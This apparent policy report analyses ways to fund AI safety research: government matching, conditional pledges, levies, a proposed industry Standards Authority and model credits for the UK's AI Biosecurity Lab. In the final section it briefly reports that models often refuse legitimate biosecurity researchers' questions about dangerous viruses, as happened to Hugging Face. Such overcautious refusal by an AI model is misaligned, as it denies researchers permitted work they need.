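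Outsiders can usually detect political interference more easily than a private donor's influence. Reporters wrote about CAISI's removed director and unpublished reports within months, and legislators can demand an agency's records. The public learned how the tobacco committee worked mainly from documents that emerged in lawsuits and leaks, decades after it began. A pooled AI fund could make itself easier to check by publishing its calls for proposals, its reviewers' conflicts of interest and the terms of its grants, including any right donors have to see papers before publication.

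## Ways to combine company money and public money

Competing labs will not pay for most of the public's benefit from safety research, and governments often lack access to the newest models. Mixed funding can partly solve both problems. There are four main designs.

| Design | Who pays | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government matching | The labs, with the government adding to whatever they give | Ideally a panel that neither side controls | Labs still free ride on each other, or relabel money they already planned to spend |
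| Conditional pledges | The labs, once enough of them have signed | The signatories, through an administrator | One lab holds out, or every lab hopes to be the one left outside |
| Levies and dues | Every company covered, and probably its customers | A regulator or a members' board | Customers move to suppliers that do not pay, or the largest members control the rules |
| In-kind contributions | Taxpayers give cash, and labs give credits, access or staff time | The public programme, within the companies' terms | The help does not suit the work, or a company withdraws it |

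### Government matching

In the four-lab example, each lab gains 10·ln(G) from total research spending of G, and the public gains 360·ln(G), with all amounts in millions of dollars. A pool of all four labs spends $40 million, but the best total for the labs and the public together is $400 million.

Suppose the government pays 90 cents of every research dollar. If the pool acts as one, it decides as follows:

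1. Another $1 million of research is worth 40/G million to the four labs together.
2. It costs them only $0.1 million, because the government pays the rest.
3. They keep adding money until 40/G = 0.1, which gives G = 400.
4. They pay 10% of the total, or $40 million, and the government pays $360 million.

The labs pay the same as they would without the match, but the combined money funds ten times as much research. Each lab keeps $49.9 million after its payment, up from $26.9 million. The right public share is 90% because the public receives 360 of every 400 units of benefit.

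Labs that act separately respond much less to the match. Each one compares its own benefit from another dollar of spending, 10/G, with the $0.10 it has to pay, so total spending stops at $100 million, of which the labs pay $10 million. That achieves 77% of the possible improvement over separate labs with no match. To get separate labs to $400 million, the government would have to pay 97.5% of the cost.

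Matching corrects for the benefit to the public, but not for the benefit each lab's money brings to the other three. It also leaves the incentive to quit the pool unchanged. If one lab leaves, the others stop at $300 million, and the lab that left is $7.1 million better off, the same as without the match.

#### If the government misjudges the benefit

Nobody knows what safety research is worth to the public, so the government would have to guess. In the table, the true public benefit is always 360·ln(G), and the labs in the pool act as a single funder. The last column shows how far the combined net benefit to the labs and the public falls short of its maximum.

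| Government's estimate of the public benefit | Share it pays | Total research | Government's bill | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160·ln(G) | 80% | $200 million | $160 million | $77 million |
| 360·ln(G) | 90% | $400 million | $360 million | None |
| 760·ln(G) | 95% | $800 million | $760 million | $123 million |

The labs pay $40 million in every row, so taxpayers bear the financial risk of a wrong estimate. Raising the share from 90% to 95% doubles the total. The labs would also have a reason to exaggerate the public benefit, because each keeps $56.8 million at the higher rate. A cap on the government's total payment would limit taxpayers' losses.

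Even so, both mistakes are much cheaper than offering no match, which leaves a shortfall of $561 million. This comparison depends on benefits growing with the logarithm of spending. If research spending beyond the first $40 million turned out to be useless, the match would waste $360 million.

A lab could also collect the match without doing any additional work. It might move $10 million of already planned testing into the pool and draw $90 million of public money. The public would still gain something if the results were made public. The government could match only spending above an agreed baseline, but it would need to see the labs' in-house safety budgets, which they mostly keep private.

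If taxpayers pay 90% of the cost, there is little reason to let the labs pick the projects. The Health Effects Institute, which the US government and vehicle makers jointly fund, leaves that choice to a committee that the sponsors do not appoint.

#### Subsidising the labs directly

A government could instead subsidise the labs' own work, for instance with cheap computing. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager modelled this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). In their model, competing developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them win. They calculated what each developer would do at different computing prices.

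When the developers are alike, subsidizing their computing makes them safer only if extra spending improves safety at least as fast as it improves performance. Otherwise the subsidy mostly speeds up the race.

Subsidising one developer can work better. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, presumably because the winner is no longer in doubt and can be careful. A smaller subsidy usually reduces the danger if the developer is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often increases it if the developer is only somewhat more worried, because the race becomes closer.

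A government would find it hard to tell a "much more" careful lab from a "somewhat more" careful one, particularly when every lab describes itself as careful. Funding shared research means it does not have to choose among them, but labs may still use better safety methods to develop AI faster.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

Demis Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Labs could make their funding conditional in the same way, through an agreement under which no lab pays unless all four sign.

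The weakness is that any one lab can block the deal or demand a favour for signing. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only once industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States pulled out, the treaty could not reach that level without Russia. In May 2004, President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification, on the same day the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization.

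With a lower threshold of three signatures, each lab would prefer to let the other three sign, because the lab that stays out keeps $34.0 million while each signatory keeps $24.0 million. All four may therefore delay signing.

A contract with a sliding scale can avoid both problems. If all four labs sign, each pays $10 million. If only three sign, each pays $4 million, for a total of $12 million. The fourth lab then keeps $24.8 million, less than the $26.9 million it would keep by joining. The three signatories keep $20.8 million each, slightly more than the $20.5 million they would get with no agreement. The contract would have to stop the three from raising their payments later, because they would be better off paying $10 million each, and the fourth lab knows that.

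Public money could make signing safer for labs. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying people who sign a conditional pledge a small sum if it fails. Suppose the government promises each of four labs $1 million if it signs an all-or-nothing contract and the contract fails. A lab that expects the others to refuse should sign to collect the $1 million, and a lab that expects them to sign should join because the research is worth more to it than its contribution. If all four sign, the contract succeeds and the government pays nothing. If one lab refuses because it thinks the research is worthless, the government owes the other three a total of $3 million and gets no research.

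The government could also make its 90% match conditional on all four labs joining. Each lab would then keep $49.9 million if they all signed and $20.5 million if any refused, so refusing would cost a lab $29.4 million. That is a strong incentive, but the labs may not believe the threat, because a government that considers the research urgent will find it hard to cancel the match over one company's refusal.

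The companies that signed the White House accord have not made this sort of pledge. They did agree to regular meetings, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and those meetings would be a convenient place to negotiate such a pledge.

### Compulsory levies

A government could use a levy to make all four labs contribute, so none could free-ride. Charging each lab $10 million would raise $40 million, and the government could also charge more than the labs would agree to pay. A levy of up to almost $26 million per lab, or about $103 million in total, would leave each lab no worse off than if they all acted alone. Above that, the labs would pay for some of the public's benefit out of their profits, or their customers would pay for it through higher prices.

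The US gas industry funded research for more than 20 years through a small surcharge that interstate pipelines added to the gas they carried. The pipelines passed the money to the Gas Research Institute, a non-profit that the industry set up in 1976 and that mostly hired outside researchers. Federal regulators reviewed the research plan and the surcharge every year.

In the early 1990s the charge was about 1.5 cents per thousand cubic feet, so a home that used 100,000 cubic feet a year paid about $1.50. The institute received roughly $200 million a year and worked on pipeline safety, better furnaces and new sources of gas. In 1991 it helped Mitchell Energy drill its first horizontal well in a Texas shale formation, years before shale gas became a large business. A company that needed a quick profit might not have paid for that work.

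Competition then made the surcharge hard to collect. Federal rules issued in 1992 made interstate pipelines carry gas for any seller on equal terms, so large customers could shop around for the cheapest supply and route. Some could use pipelines that ran within a single state and did not collect the charge. Interstate pipelines that had to cut their prices to keep a customer could pay the institute less. In 1998 regulators approved a settlement that phased out the surcharge by 2004, and in 2000 the institute merged with another gas research organisation. The merged organisation had to depend much more on contracts and voluntary contributions.

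The charge was small, at only about a quarter of 1% of the price of gas for households. It failed mainly because some buyers could avoid it and their competitors could not. An AI levy would have the same weakness if it applied only to American labs, since customers could switch to a foreign model. A charge on all AI services sold in a country, wherever the developer is based, would be harder to avoid, but it would still miss people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

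### FINRA and the planned Standards Authority

Membership dues work like a levy if a company cannot do business without joining. For example, American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which charges fees based mainly on members' revenue, staff and trading. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Free riding is rare because a broker that stops paying eventually loses its right to operate.

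In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an AI version, described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The labs would pay for the body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, labs would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could sell it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

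The White House had drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, 李 reported. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. The three companies decided to go ahead without the government and form a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

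#### What the Authority would do

The Authority might run tests itself, besides setting standards for testing, accident reporting and audits. Some members of the working group thought that CAISI, the US government's testing office, lacked the resources to do enough, but they had not settled how to divide the work. The British government's AI Security Institute wants to help developers establish best practice that could later become formal standards, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

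Although the plans do not include research grants, the Authority would have to develop any tests it ran itself, which is a kind of safety research. But its members would probably want tests they can use soon and have little reason to spend their dues on alignment theory. The Authority could reserve part of its dues for long-term work, as the electric utilities' research institute did.

The companies have not published a budget or a formula for dues. Without a law that requires membership, a company could refuse to pay and keep selling its models. Stan noted in September that the Authority's enforcement powers were still undefined.

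#### Who might be left out

Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected in the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, but the Authority would set that threshold. The working group had not settled the rules for membership. According to 李, some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers, who might have little say in the standards. Someone who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and politicians sometimes create one in response to public worry.

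#### Its status in December 2026

The Authority does not appear to have launched. In late September the working group was still discussing who should lead it and had not approached some of the people on its list. The companies hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not seem to have announced an opening, a chief executive or a budget since September.

Because of the delay, the six signatories of the White House accord will probably have to choose their external auditors before the Authority can accredit any. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the signatories agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, though the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord does not define who is qualified or what counts as independent, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells such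 assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both terms undefined.

Even a successful Authority would not have to be the only safeguard. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### Would levies and dues hurt small companies?

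A common objection to a fixed charge is that it falls hardest on small companies. A few AI companies already pay flat dues to the Shared AI License Foundation, though not for safety research. Its members, which include Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, can use each other's patents on the basic technology of AI models. Each pays $25,000 a year, with possible discounts for young companies, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*. Most start-ups could afford that, but dues from the ten named members would total only $250,000 a year, less than one average grant from the AI Safety Fund.

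A safety fund would need much more, so the way it divides the cost would matter. The table compares three hypothetical rules.

| Company's yearly revenue | Flat dues of $1 million | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million (10% of revenue) | $10,000 | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 million (0.1%) | $1 million | $900,000 |
| $10 billion | $1 million (0.01%) | $10 million | $9.9 million |

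Charging companies only on revenue above a threshold solves most of the problem with payments and avoids a sudden jump in cost when a company's revenue grows just past $100 million.

The cost of complying with standards is harder to fix. A start-up may need the same expensive audit as a lab a thousand times its size. Desai warned that an assessment process too costly for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market, and wanted requirements to match the risk. A company that builds a scheduling assistant on another lab's model, for example, should not have to repeat that lab's tests for biological weapons.

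Large companies can also use a joint body to protect their position. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reported the FTC chairman's warning about "moat digging". The warning concerned an antitrust exemption rather than a research levy, but it applies to any body whose biggest payers control its rules. Weighting votes by payment would let the largest labs win every dispute, but giving each member one vote would let small companies spend the large ones' money. A board with an independent majority, as Hassabis proposed, would be better than either.

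The objection is much stronger against a standards body than against a research fund, because a standard can keep a small company out of the market. A fund that exempts small companies from its levy and publishes its results gives them research they could not have afforded, and they probably have the fewest safety researchers of their own.

### Credits for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab combines £100 million from the British government with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UA.News' *UK government announces £600 million to protect against AI threats*. Basecamp Research, a London start-up, will also provide support. The lab is part of a government package of about £600 million, and the items UA.News listed add up to roughly that amount without the credits.

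The lab is an independent non-profit, so it should be able to choose its own research, but the companies decide which models the credits cover and on what terms. This arrangement works well if the lab needs to use AI heavily, for instance to search millions of genetic sequences for signs of an engineered virus.

If running a model costs a hypothetical 40% of the list price, the full £200 million of credits would cost OpenAI and Anthropic £80 million. If the lab used only half of the credits, the companies' cost would be £40 million. The credits are offered as "up to" £200 million, and any that go unused cost the companies almost nothing.

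The lab may find it hard to use all £200 million of credits. If it employed 80 scientists and the credits lasted five years, each scientist would have to use £500,000 of credits a year. The credits' value to the lab also depends on what it would have bought anyway. If it had planned to spend £30 million of its own cash on these models, the credits free that £30 million for salaries and equipment. The other £170 million pays for extra use that the lab had considered less important than its other needs.

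Credits also don't guarantee suitable access. Models often refuse questions about dangerous viruses that a biosecurity researcher may have to ask. Hugging Face ran into similar refusals when it analysed the July break-in. The lab may need versions with some safeguards relaxed, along with strict security to keep them from anyone else.

A lab that depends on two companies' models may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass those companies. A written agreement could reduce this risk by setting how long access lasts, guaranteeing that it continues after an unfavourable result, and requiring notice before a company retires a model that an experiment still needs. The lab should also keep enough cash to rent computing elsewhere. Credits for Claude or ChatGPT will not cover tests of open-weight models, which someone planning a biological attack might prefer.
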